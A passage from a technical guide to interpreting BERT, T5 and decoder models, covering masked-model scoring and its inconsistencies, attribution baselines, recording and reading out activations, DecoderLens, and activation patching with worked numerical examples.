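Changing one word can also affect more of a sentence's score in a masked model than in a decoder. Salazar and colleagues give the example "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs", which becomes ungrammatical if "have" is replaced with "has". In GPT-2, the words before the verb have the same scores in both versions, so any difference starts at the verb. In BERT, the verb is part of the context whenever another word is masked, so every term in the sum can change. Masking only the verb and explaining the logit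 of "have" minus the logit of "has" is an easier way to find out which words favour "have".

### Words of several pieces

The pseudo-log-likelihood gives inflated scores to words that the tokenizer splits. For example, BERT's cased vocabulary splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When one piece is masked, the other two make it easy to predict. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) show this in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, and also show that the scores of rare words are inflated most, because tokenizers tend to split them.

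The paper compares the original score with two alternatives. One masks the current piece and all later pieces of the same word, and the other masks the whole word for every piece. In an example with invented numbers, a tokenizer splits "souvenir" into only two pieces, "sou" and "venir", in the sentence "The traveler lost the souvenir". With both pieces masked, the model gives "sou" a probability of 0.002 and "venir" 0.001. The probability of "sou" rises to 0.95 when "venir" is visible, and that of "venir" rises to 0.90 when "sou" is visible.

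| Scoring | Probability of "sou" | Probability of "venir" | Product | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask one piece at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | −0.16 |
| Mask the current and later pieces | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.0018 | −6.32 |
| Mask the whole word | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | −13.12 |

The original method scores "souvenir" too high, as almost certain. Masking the whole word scores it too low, because the model has to predict "venir" without seeing that the word starts with "sou". Kauf and Ivanova recommend the middle method, which predicts each token using only the earlier tokens within the same word, as a decoder would, but leaves the rest of the sentence visible on both sides.

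On sentences of this kind, in which BERT's tokenizer splits about a fifth of the words, the original method gave better scores, on average, to sentences with more tokens. Both alternatives reversed this. On BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, the middle method raised the accuracy of two BERT and two RoBERTa models by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The effect is small because the sentences in each pair are almost the same. All the tests were in English, and Kauf and Ivanova caution that the method may work less well in languages that build long words from many pieces.

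To explain "souvenir", the analyst needs two masked inputs. In the first, both pieces are masked, and the analyst attributes the log-probability of "sou". In the second, only "venir" is masked, and "sou" stays fixed so that it can't receive credit. The sum of the two attributions measures how much the rest of the sentence supports the word. The original method would give nearly all the credit for "sou" to "venir", so the explanation would show little more than that the word is spelled correctly.

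The number of blanks also indicates the length of the missing text. Two blanks mean that either one two-token word or two words are missing, which makes "wallet" unlikely if it is a single token. Contrasting "souvenir" with "wallet" therefore requires inputs of different lengths, and part of the difference in score comes from the number of blanks.

### An explanation for one masking pattern

The probability of "souvenir" depends on the order in which the blanks are filled. Filling them from left to right gives $0.002 \times 0.90 = 0.0018$. Filling them from right to left gives $0.001 \times 0.95 = 0.00095$, about half as much. These results are inconsistent, because a single joint distribution over the two pieces would give the same probability in either order.

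BERT's design does not guarantee that they are equal. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains this by counting the probabilities that can be set independently. For texts of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, a joint distribution has $V^L - 1$ of these, and a left-to-right model supplies exactly that many. A masked model with a single blank supplies $L(V^L - V^{L-1})$. For two tokens and a vocabulary of two words, the joint distribution has 3 and the masked model supplies 4, so the masked model's probabilities may not be consistent with any single joint distribution. Other masking patterns add more probabilities.

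To measure the problem, Young and colleagues used groups of four word pairs in the same context, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Any joint distribution must satisfy

$$\frac{P(\text{cats} \mid \text{brown})}{P(\text{dogs} \mid \text{brown})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{brown} \mid \text{dogs})}{P(\text{white} \mid \text{dogs})} = \frac{P(\text{brown} \mid \text{cats})}{P(\text{white} \mid \text{cats})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{cats} \mid \text{white})}{P(\text{dogs} \mid \text{white})} .$$

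Both sides express how much more likely "brown cats" is than "white dogs". The left side uses "brown dogs" as the intermediate phrase, and the right side uses "white cats". If a model's ratios are 4 and 0.5 on the left but 3 and 2 on the right, multiplying them makes "brown cats" twice as likely as "white dogs" on the left and six times as likely on the right.

For 7,431 such groups, Young and colleagues calculated one of the eight probabilities from the other seven and compared it with RoBERTa's own value. The log-probabilities differed on average by 0.836 in the base model and 0.792 in the large one, or a factor of about 2.2 to 2.3. The calculated value combines the errors of seven predictions, so a single prediction need not be that far off. Young and colleagues admit that their method of building the groups was somewhat unprincipled and may have affected the figures.

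T5 has the same problem when it fills gaps. Young and colleagues masked different parts of a question and gave the decoder the missing text as a prefix. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter relative of T5, gave different answers to two such versions of a multiple-choice question 14% of the time on average.

*CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) tested the two filling orders on pairs of neighbouring words in news articles and Wikipedia text. It compared seven masked models with eleven autoregressive ones from the Flan-T5 and Llama 2 families. In the masked models, the difference between the two orders was typically close to zero but varied widely from pair to pair. In most of the autoregressive models, it was biased in one direction. The statistical test found a bias in all 18 models on Wikipedia text and in 16 on news, though with tens of thousands of word pairs even a tiny bias can be significant.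 This doesn't contradict the counting argument for left-to-right models, because Llama 2 had to fill the gaps by following an instruction, and each filling order used different prompts, so the results for the two orders need not agree.

The difference Wagner and colleagues measure is also a difference between two attributions when the explained score is a log-probability and deletion means masking. With the illustrative numbers, masking "sou" lowers the log-probability of "venir" by $\ln(0.90/0.001) = 6.80$, and masking "venir" lowers that of "sou" by $\ln(0.95/0.002) = 6.16$. In a joint distribution, the two drops would be equal, because the evidence that one word provides for another is the same in both directions. Here they differ by 0.64, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two filling orders, $\ln(0.0018/0.00095)$.

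An asymmetry between two deletion scores may therefore show only that the model's predictions for different masking patterns are inconsistent with each other. It is not enough to conclude that "hairy" depends on "dog" more than "dog" depends on "hairy" in the language the model learned. Each score still correctly describes what the model did with one set of masked positions, so a report should state which positions were masked. Repeating the attribution with another word masked is also sensible. If the ranking of the remaining words changes a lot, the explanation applies only to the original masking pattern.

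### Zero, padding and mask baselines

The mask token, which T5 lacks, is a natural baseline for BERT's context words. The table compares it with the zero and padding baselines:

| Baseline for every token | Credit for the blank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of zeros | possible | zero may not mean "no information" to the model |
| Padding token | possible | the model normally ignores padding, so its embedding may have no useful meaning |
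| Mask token | none | ordinary fine-tuned classifiers have not seen it since pretraining |

The masked position already holds the mask token, so its attribution is zero when the baseline is also the mask token, however strongly the prediction depends on it. A baseline of zeros differs from the mask embedding, so the masked position can receive nonzero attribution.

Suppose the logit of "dog" is 9 for the actual input, 4 when all four words are masked, and 1 when all four token embeddings are zero. The mask baseline divides a change of 5 among "my", "is" and "hairy". The zero baseline divides a change of 8 among these words and the blank. If the blank gets 2, that is the effect of having a mask token at that position, and it doesn't explain why the model chose "dog". Holding the blank fixed gives it no attribution, even when the other words start from zero.

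Even a text consisting only of blanks shows the model the number of tokens, and the model can still guess that a common word is more likely than a rare one. The attribution measures what the context words add to that guess. BERT also rarely saw so many blanks at once in training, so the value of $F$ at this baseline may be somewhat arbitrary.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) objects to replacing tokens with zeros, because this assumes that the zero vector carries no information. Its method, DiffMask, learns a replacement vector instead. DiffMask trains a small network to replace as many input tokens as possible with this vector while keeping the model's output nearly the same. The paper applies the method to BERT models for sentiment and question answering. Learning the vector avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline, but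 it requires training for each model, and the results depend on the training objective.

For fine-tuned classifiers, researchers disagree about whether to replace words with the mask token. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) left it out of their comparison in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* because it never appears when a classifier is trained. Enguehard (2023) recommends it in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, arguing that the model learned during pretraining to use it in place of any word, whereas the untrained padding embedding could happen to be close to a particular word.

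Enguehard's results support using the mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients. One measure was comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the 20% of words with the highest scores. On SST-2, a set of film review sentences, BERT's comprehensiveness was 0.235 with a padding baseline and 0.345 with a mask baseline. The gains were larger for RoBERTa and for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

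Another measure in the same study, log-odds, isn't comparable between the two baselines. Gradient times input uses no baseline, so its results should have stayed the same. Its comprehensiveness for BERT on SST-2 stayed at 0.092, but its log-odds score changed from −0.454 to −0.263. This suggests that the log-odds test replaced words with the padding token in one case and the mask token in the other.

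The number of integration steps needs checking for each text, whichever baseline is used. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) tested different step counts on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*. For the large BERT model on 100 news articles, more than 60 articles came within 5% of completeness in 100 steps or fewer, and 98 did so within 1,000. But the error didn't fall steadily as steps were added, and for some articles it exceeded 700% even with 5,000 steps. The gradient can be near zero along most of the path and very large over a short stretch, which evenly spaced steps may miss.

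These percentages are relative to the change in output, so a small error can produce a very large percentage when the input and the baseline have nearly the same score. The absolute error is therefore worth checking too. Makino and colleagues advise adding steps until the error settles for each text, instead of choosing one number of steps for a whole dataset.

### Changing the path from baseline to input

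Halfway along the path of integrated gradients, every word is a mixture of its own embedding and the baseline's. No such sentence occurs in training, and the mixtures may together mean something different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients, Enguehard's method, moves one word at a time and leaves all the others at their actual values. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the original sentence with only that word masked, and the score is

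$$s_i = \sum_k (x_{ik} - \bar{x}^{\,i}_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^{\,i} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}^{\,i})\big)}{\partial x_{ik}} \, d\alpha = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i}) .$$

Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't affect their ranking.

The right-hand side is the deletion score of word $i$ when the mask token replaces it. Apart from integration error, Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore gives every word the same score as masking it and running the model again. The integral adds only a breakdown of each word's score across the coordinates of its embedding. For a 25-word sentence, with 50 integration steps per word, the method takes 1,250 gradient calculations, while masking each word takes 26 forward passes and no gradients. Enguehard's comparison doesn't include deletion.

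The scores also have the same weaknesses as deletion, such as missing information that two words both carry.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) changes the path differently. The method moves all the words together, but along a route through the embeddings of real words instead of a straight line. The gradients then come from points that the model is more likely to handle normally. Enguehard objects that a sequence of real words can still form a sentence with a different meaning.

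Enguehard compared the three methods on classifiers for film reviews. The table gives the comprehensiveness on SST-2, where higher is better:

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Integrated gradients | mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Discretized | mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
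| Sequential | padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Sequential | mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

The study made 27 comparisons for each baseline, across three datasets and three measures. The discretized method beat ordinary integrated gradients in 25 of them when the baseline was padding, but lost in 26 when it was the mask token. The apparent advantage of a path through real words therefore came largely from using a poor baseline for the straight path.

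With the mask token, the sequential method beat ordinary integrated gradients in 23 of the 27 comparisons. The exceptions were two measures for DistilBERT and one for RoBERTa on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and one for RoBERTa on the longer IMDB reviews. The measures somewhat favour the sequential method, because they test the effect of removing words and the method scores each word by the effect of removing it alone. The measures remove a fifth of the words at once, so the method isn't guaranteed to do well, but methods that divide credit on some other principle are at a disadvantage.

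The method's main practical drawback is that it is slow. On one GPU, explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT or RoBERTa. Enguehard suggests using fewer steps. With 10 steps per word, the method still scored higher on comprehensiveness for BERT on SST-2 than ordinary integrated gradients did with about the same amount of computation (0.373 compared with 0.352). Masking each word and rerunning the model would be much faster still.

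*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) returns to paths that stay close to real words, and reports better results than existing methods on almost all measures for sentiment classification and question answering. Such a ranking is hard to interpret without knowing each method's baseline, because changing the baseline reversed the order of two methods in Enguehard's tests. Repeating the comparison on ModernBERT would also be worthwhile for analysts who use it, because BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT all date from 2018 or 2019.

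### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

Kim and colleagues avoid artificial replacements. In their example, a classifier rates the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma seem important, but they suspect that the classifier is reacting to an unfamiliar input.

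Their method, input marginalization, asks how the classifier would respond on average to the words that could plausibly stand in that position. BERT supplies the probability of each candidate $v$ at the masked position $i$, and the classifier's prediction without the original word is the weighted average

$$P(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} P(c \mid x_{i \to v}) \, P_{\mathrm{BERT}}(v \mid x_{\setminus i}),$$

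where $c$ is the class and $x_{i \to v}$ is the text with $v$ at position $i$. The attribution is the log-odds of the class for the original text minus the log-odds of this average. In the example, replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it has little weight. Replacing it with "a" leaves the probability at 0.977.

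BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 tokens, and the classifier must run once for each candidate. Kim and colleagues therefore skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

They compared marginalization with replacement by the padding token, which they call "zero" because it is token number 0 in the vocabulary. Over 500 explanations, words that people had labelled as emotionally neutral received an average score of 0.053 with marginalization and 0.175 with padding. Marginalization also did better in a test that gradually replaced the highest-scoring words and tracked the predicted probability. The area under the curve was 0.497 for marginalization and 0.528 for padding (lower is better). The test drew its replacement words from BERT, much as marginalization does, which may account for part of this small difference.

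Averaging over likely words can also understate the importance of a word the classifier depends on. Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive with its original word and 0.10 with any other word in that position. If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.99, the average is 0.94, and the word gets almost no credit. The score measures what the word adds to the rest of the sentence, so a predictable word scores low even if the classifier's decision depends on it.

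Marginalization should be unnecessary when pretrained BERT is predicting a masked word. To remove the influence of "hairy" on the prediction of "dog", an analyst would average the probability of "dog" over all words that could replace "hairy", weighting each replacement by its probability when both positions are masked. In a joint distribution, this average equals the probability of "dog" with both positions masked, which BERT computes in a single pass. BERT's predictions don't fit one joint distribution exactly, so the two results can differ. Comparing them on a few sentences shows how much this matters for the text being studied. This shortcut doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier, although fine-tuning the classifier with masks can make masked inputs more like its training data.

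## Recording activations and reading them out

Attribution shows which input tokens affected a prediction, but not what the layers in between computed. Recording those layers' states can help show this, but a recording is valid only for the text that produced it. Model types also differ in how much of the text each state depends on.

### When a recording stays valid

Under a causal mask, each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. When GPT-2 adds "barking" to "Can you stop the dog from", the states of the first six words don't change. One pass over the finished text therefore recovers the states used for every prediction, apart from rounding differences. This requires dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, to be off.

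T5's encoder states depend on the whole source but not on the output. Its decoder states depend on the preceding output tokens and, through cross-attention, on the source. If the output changes from "Das ist gut" to "Das ist schön", the encoder recording remains valid, as do the decoder states at the start token, "Das" and "ist". The logits at "ist" include scores for both "gut" and "schön". If the source changes from "That is good" to "That is bad", the analyst has to record both stacks again.

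Masking another word in BERT's input also changes the states at words that remain visible. For example, masking "hairy" as well as "dog" changes the state at "my". Each masking pattern therefore requires its own pass, and a model that writes by filling blanks over repeated rounds requires a new recording for each round.

For a 20-token source and a 10-token output, T5 with teacher forcing scores all ten output tokens in one encoder pass and one decoder pass. Scoring the same tokens one at a time with BERT takes ten passes over the joined 30-token text, each with a different output token masked.

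The base versions of T5 and BERT have 12 layers per stack and states of 768 numbers. At four bytes per number, saving every state, including the embeddings, takes about 1.2 MB for T5 and 12 MB for BERT. Saving only the state at the blank in each pass reduces BERT's total to 0.4 MB.

| Recording | Size per layer | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| T5 encoder states | 20 vectors | any source token changes |
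| T5 encoder attention weights | 20 × 20 per head | any source token changes |
| T5 decoder states | 10 vectors | the source or an earlier output token changes |
| T5 decoder self-attention weights | 10 × 10 per head | the source or an earlier output token changes |
| T5 cross-attention weights | 10 × 20 per head | the source or an earlier output token changes |
| BERT states, for one masking pattern | 30 vectors | any token or blank changes |

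The Transformers library returns the five T5 recordings separately. Hugging Face's *T5* reference page gives the size of all three kinds of attention weights as sequence length by sequence length. In cross-attention, though, the two lengths usually differ, because the rows are output positions and the columns are source positions.

### Matching states to tokens

The state at one index can predict the token at another. For the output "Das ist gut", with each word as a single token, T5's decoder works as follows:

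| Index | Decoder input | Predicted token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | Das |
| 1 | Das | ist |
| 2 | ist | gut |
| 3 | gut | end-of-sentence token |

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that the decoder input is the target text shifted one place to the right, with a start token in front. In T5, the logits at index 2 therefore predict the token at index 2 of the target text. GPT-2 has a single token sequence, and its logits at index 2 predict the token at index 3. BERT's logits at index 2 predict the token at index 2, which is "dog" in "my dog is hairy" because a special token occupies index 0. The one-position shift used in GPT-2 scripts must therefore be removed for BERT and for T5's target text.

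Special tokens cause similar errors. TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and changing internal states, puts a beginning-of-text token in front of a prompt by default, even for models that never saw one in training. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, this is the usual reason for positions that are off by one. Printing the tokens next to their indices before reading any state is an easy way to catch the error.

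### Recording while the model generates

Programs that generate text normally cache the keys and values of earlier positions. Keys are the vectors from which attention computes its weights, and values are the vectors it averages using those weights. With the cache, the decoder needs only the newest token at each step and returns a state for only that position.

A hook on an encoder layer runs once and receives all 20 states. With the cache, a hook on a decoder layer runs ten times for the ten-token output and receives one state each time, so a script that keeps only the latest result loses nine of the ten decoder states. Without the cache, the decoder hook receives one state at the first step, two at the second and so on, for a total of 55 states, 45 of them repeats.

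It is simpler to generate the text first, save its tokens, and then run the finished text once with teacher forcing. Saving the tokens is essential if they are sampled, because generating again may produce a different text. This also avoids a complication of beam search, which develops several candidate outputs in parallel and can reorder them between steps.

The cache cannot replace a recording because it contains keys and values rather than hidden states. In T5, it holds one set for self-attention and another for cross-attention. The cross-attention keys and values depend only on the source, so the model computes them at the first decoding step and reuses them. Hooks on the matrices that produce them therefore run only at that step.

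TransformerLens's `return_cache` option can run the second pass automatically, but only for a single text from a decoder-only model. The option raises an error with encoder-decoder models, so T5 users have to run the second pass themselves. T5's generated output already begins with the start token, so users can pass it unchanged as decoder input. If they pass it as the target text instead, the library adds another start token, which shifts every state by one position.

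### Padding and normalization

Padding on the left shifts the indices of a text's tokens. If a program pads a 20-token source to 26 tokens this way, the first token moves from index 0 to index 6. In T5, the states of the real tokens stay the same as long as the attention mask excludes the padding, because the model's position biases depend only on the distance between tokens. Hugging Face therefore allows padding on either side for T5. BERT has a separate embedding for each position, so padding on the left changes its states unless the user also corrects the position numbers. Both models also produce states at the padding positions, and an average over the text must exclude them.

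The meaning of a recorded state also depends on where the model normalizes. GPT-2 and T5 add the result of each attention or feed-forward step to the unnormalized state, so the recordings form a running sum. Subtracting one layer's state from the next gives exactly what the later layer added. BERT normalizes after each addition, so subtraction doesn't isolate what the layer added.

Suppose one step in a BERT-like model receives the state $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and adds $(2, 0, 0, -2)$. The sum is $(3, 1, -1, -3)$. Normalization, leaving aside its learned scale, divides the sum by its standard deviation, 2.24, and gives about $(1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34)$. Subtracting the original state from the normalized one gives $(0.34, -0.55, 0.55, -0.34)$. The middle coordinates seem to have changed most, although the step added nothing to them. To find out what a BERT layer contributes, the analyst has to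 record each attention and feed-forward output before the model adds it to the state.

According to a development note mirrored on GitCode, BART and the Marian translation models normalize after each step, like BERT and unlike T5. The same hook name can also refer to different points in the computation. In most models, TransformerLens' `hook_mlp_in` records the unnormalized state before the feed-forward step, but in BERT-style models it records the state after attention.

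### Current tools for T5 and BERT

| Tool | T5 and BERT | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers library | returns layer states and attention weights for both | other internal values need hooks |
| TransformerLens 3 | has an adapter for each | no automatic recording of generated T5 text |
| nnsight | can wrap both as PyTorch models | the ready-made language model class is meant for autoregressive models |

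Earlier versions of TransformerLens rebuilt each model inside the library, which made new designs slow to add and could introduce differences from the original. In April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a replacement called TransformerBridge, which keeps the Hugging Face model and adds hooks through an adapter for each of 48 model designs. The adapters listed in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* include BERT and T5, and the T5 adapter also covers variants such as Flan-T5. An adapter for a design doesn't guarantee that anyone has verified a particular model, so it is worth checking with the library's `check_model_support` function.

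TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists hook names for typical decoder-only models, which have a single stack of blocks. T5 has two stacks, so it makes sense to print the model's list of hooks before writing a script. Older scripts may use a separate T5 class, which generates text without a cache, according to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedEncoderDecoder*.

nnsight lets the user read or change any internal value inside a block of ordinary Python code. Its package page, PyPI's *nnsight*, claims support for any PyTorch model. The code has to follow the order of the computation, so for T5 it should read the encoder's layers before the decoder's. A forum post by its developers, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, describes the `LanguageModel` class as a convenience for autoregressive models. For T5 and BERT, the general wrapper is the safer choice.

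The Transformers library's default attention code is fast but doesn't return attention weights, so recording them with any of these tools requires a slower version. According to TransformerLens' notes on its Gemma adapters, the two versions are mathematically equivalent but differ slightly numerically. Recordings being compared should therefore all come from the same version.

### Reading a state as a prediction

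In a decoder, a vocabulary readout applies the final normalization and the output matrix $W_U$ to the state $h_l$ after layer $l$:

$$\text{logits}_l = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h_l) .$$

This is the logit lens, which the writer nostalgebraist introduced for GPT models in 2020. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) explains that it can work because residual connections make each layer refine the same state, so intermediate states gradually approach the final one. Applying the logit lens to T5's decoder state at "ist" shows the layer at which "gut" becomes the most likely next word. The Tuned Lens, a later version, first passes the state through a learned transformation, which its developers found more reliable.

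Reading out T5's states has two pitfalls. First, the last entry in a list of recorded states may already include the final normalization. The analyst can check by comparing that entry with the final state that the Transformers library returns separately, which is normalized. Second, the original T5 divides the normalized state by the square root of its dimension (27.7 for the base model) before computing the logits. Skipping this division keeps the tokens in the correct order but exaggerates the differences between them. For example, if two tokens' logits should differ by 0.1 in the base model, their probability ratio is 1.1 with the division and 16 without it.

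Logit lens code written for TransformerLens 2 can give different results in version 3. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, version 2 merged the normalization's learned scale into the output matrix when it loaded a model, while version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. Code that multiplies states by the output matrix alone depends on this merging. Running the model's full normalization and output layers gives the right logits whether or not the scale has been merged.

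BERT has a prediction head between the last layer and the vocabulary. The head multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ and normalizes the result before comparing it with the embedding table $W_E$:

$$\text{logits}_l = W_E \, \mathrm{LN}\big(g(W h_l + b)\big) + c .$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are biases. Multiplying a state directly by the embedding table skips the first part of the head, so the result isn't the prediction BERT would make from that state. As with attribution, we read the state at the blank.

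BERT's masked-language-modeling head was trained only on the final layer's states, and BERT has no unnormalized running sum connecting the early layers to the last. A nonsensical prediction at layer 3 may therefore mean only that the head can't decode that layer's state. Classifiers built on BERT usually lack this head. An analyst can attach the pretrained model's head, but fine-tuning may have changed the states it receives.

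### Reading encoder layers with DecoderLens

T5's encoder has no output layer of its own, and no residual connection links it to the decoder. Langedijk and colleagues therefore use the whole decoder as the readout. Their method, DecoderLens, takes the encoder states after layer $i$ and gives them to the decoder in place of the final ones:

$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(x, i) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(x)_i)\big),$$

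where $x$ is the source and $f$ is the encoder's final normalization, if it has one. The decoder then writes a complete text. A 24-layer encoder needs one encoder pass and 24 generations, one for each layer. In the Transformers library, the `encoder_outputs` argument accepts the replacement states. They need to go through the final normalization first, because the library treats them as finished encoder output. As a test of the code, the last layer should reproduce the model's normal output.

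Fluent text is weak evidence about the encoder, because the decoder can write it without much help. This was clearest in a small model that Langedijk and colleagues trained to find variable values that make a logical formula true. Even when the decoder received random noise, it wrote variables and values in the right format and order. The useful measure was how often the model's answers were correct, compared with the 29% expected from picking well-formed answers at random.

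The embeddings and the first two of the six encoder layers did no better. From the third layer, the model could solve simple conjunctions, in which each variable's value follows directly from its own part of the formula. It still failed on formulas with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. For "not $d$ exclusive-or not $a$", the third layer made both variables false because both appear with "not". The fourth layer corrected this by making $d$ true. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that the encoder first gathers local information about each variable and combines it later.

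The translation model NLLB-600M shows a similar progression. One English test sentence was about a man who appeared on a shopping channel. Given the output of the first of the model's 12 encoder layers, the decoder wrote fluent French about television. With layer 4, the translation said that the channel was for sale. Layer 5 gave a nearly correct translation, but the date didn't change from "2017" to "late 2017" until layer 11. Across 1,012 sentences per language pair, translation quality rose steeply around the middle layers, except into Zulu and Xhosa. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the decoder may handle intermediate encoder states poorly when translating into these languages, so the missing rise doesn't show that the encoder processes the English source later.

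The same caution applies to speech recognition. In Whisper-medium, the first seven of 24 encoder layers typically produced no text, and the next several produced irrelevant or repeated words. In one example, layer 15 produced most of the correct sentence but had "not news" instead of "not in use", which layer 21 corrected. The early layers must carry information about the speech, since every later layer depends on them, but the decoder can't read it in that form. Langedijk and colleagues call this representational drift and note that a learned transformation might reduce it, but they didn't train one. Transcription became accurate at earlier layers than translation into English did. This is better evidence of a real difference, because the same model processed the same recordings in both tasks.

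Their most surprising result comes from Flan-T5. They asked models with 0.78, 3.0 and 11.3 billion parameters for the capitals of 193 countries. With normal capitalization, some intermediate encoder layer gave more correct answers than the last one in all three models. The 3-billion-parameter model answered a question about Colombia like this:

| Encoder layer | Answer |
|---|---|
| 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
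| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 24 | bogota |

When the prompts were all in lower case, the last layer was always the best. Langedijk and colleagues suspect that tokenization is responsible. The tokenizer split 188 of the lower-case country names into several pieces, compared with 87 of the capitalized ones, and the encoder may need more layers to combine them.

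The DecoderLens paper interprets the result for capitalized prompts as a sign that the intermediate layers encode geographical knowledge better than the last one. But the decoder may supply some of that knowledge. It could receive only a clear representation of "capital of Colombia" from layer 12 and retrieve "Bogotá" from its own weights. DecoderLens can't distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't show whether the model's normal answer depends on what layer 12 contains. To test that dependence, an analyst has to replace the states at that layer and measure how the answer changes.

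## Swapping activations to test causes

Activation patching tests whether a prediction depends on a given state, since a state can contain information that the model never uses.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure as three runs. The clean run processes the original input, and the program records its states. The corrupted run processes an input that differs in the information of interest. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but gives one component its clean state, and the rest of the model continues from there. If $F$ is the explained score, the patch recovers this share of the effect:

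$$R = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}}{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, normalize logit differences in the same way. The table sets up the three runs for each model type, with illustrative numbers:

| | Decoder-only model | T5 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | "The key to the cabinets" | source "That is good", prefix "Das ist" | "The key to the cabinets (blank) old" |
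| Corrupted input | "The keys to the cabinets" | source "That is bad", prefix "Das ist" | "The keys to the cabinets (blank) old" |
| Explained score | logit of "is" minus "are" | logit of "gut" minus "schlecht" | logit of "is" minus "are" at the blank |
| Patched state | "key", after layer 4 | "good", final encoder state | "key", after layer 4 |
| Clean, corrupted and patched scores | 3, −2, 1 | 4, −4, 2.4 | 3, −2, 0 |
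| Recovered share | 60% | 80% | 40% |

For the decoder-only model, the share is $(1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6$, or 60%. The shares of different states don't have to add up to 100%, and a single share can be negative or above 100%.

The two inputs need the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond. T5 also needs the same decoder prefix in both runs, because if each run generated its own translation, the decoder states could differ because of earlier output words as well as the source.

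Adding random noise to the embeddings avoids having to find a matching word, but it gives the model an unusual input. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites work by Zhang and Nanda and by Heimersheim and Nanda, who warn that patching results depend on how the input is corrupted, the measure used and the size of the patched component.

An analyst can also do the reverse and put a corrupted state into the clean run. Suppose two states both encode the grammatical number of "key", and either is enough for the model to predict "is". Restoring one of them in the corrupted run recovers the whole effect, but corrupting one of them in the clean run changes nothing. So even when restoring a state recovers 100% of the effect, the model may have another route to the answer.

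### What the causal mask guarantees

In a decoder-only model, the later word "key" can't affect the state at "The", so that state is the same in the clean and corrupted runs at every layer. Patching it must have no effect apart from rounding error. Any other result points to a bug, such as an off-by-one index.

This test doesn't work on BERT or T5's encoder. "The" can attend to "key" from the first attention layer on, so corrupting a word changes the states on both sides of it. Only the input embeddings at the other positions stay the same, and patching those doesn't test the hooks in later layers.

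Other exact tests still work:

- Patching all positions after the same layer of BERT or a decoder-only model must recover 100%, because the later layers have no other input. Patching all of T5's final encoder states must do the same if the prefix is fixed.
- Patching the state that produces the prediction, after the last layer, must recover 100%. In T5 this is the decoder state at "ist", and in BERT it is the state at the blank.
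- The first self-attention step in T5's decoder comes before any cross-attention. With a fixed prefix, patching its output must have zero effect.
- If the analyst corrupts a prefix token instead of the source, patching any encoder state must have zero effect, as must patching a decoder state before the changed token.

Losing the zero-effect test also affects comparisons between models. If the corrupted word is "cabinets", the causal mask in GPT-2 prevents any effect at the four earlier positions, while in BERT every position can have one. Counting the positions with an effect would therefore make BERT's processing look more spread out than GPT-2's, partly because only GPT-2 has a causal mask.

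Recent studies of search encoders group positions to make such results easier to read. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) patches one position at a time and averages the effects within categories, such as gendered words, words that match the query and all other words in the document. These averages can hide an effect that is spread over many positions. If one gendered word recovers 40% and forty other words recover 2% each, the average is 40% for the gendered category and 2% for the other, although the forty words could matter more together. Patching the whole group at once would measure their joint effect.

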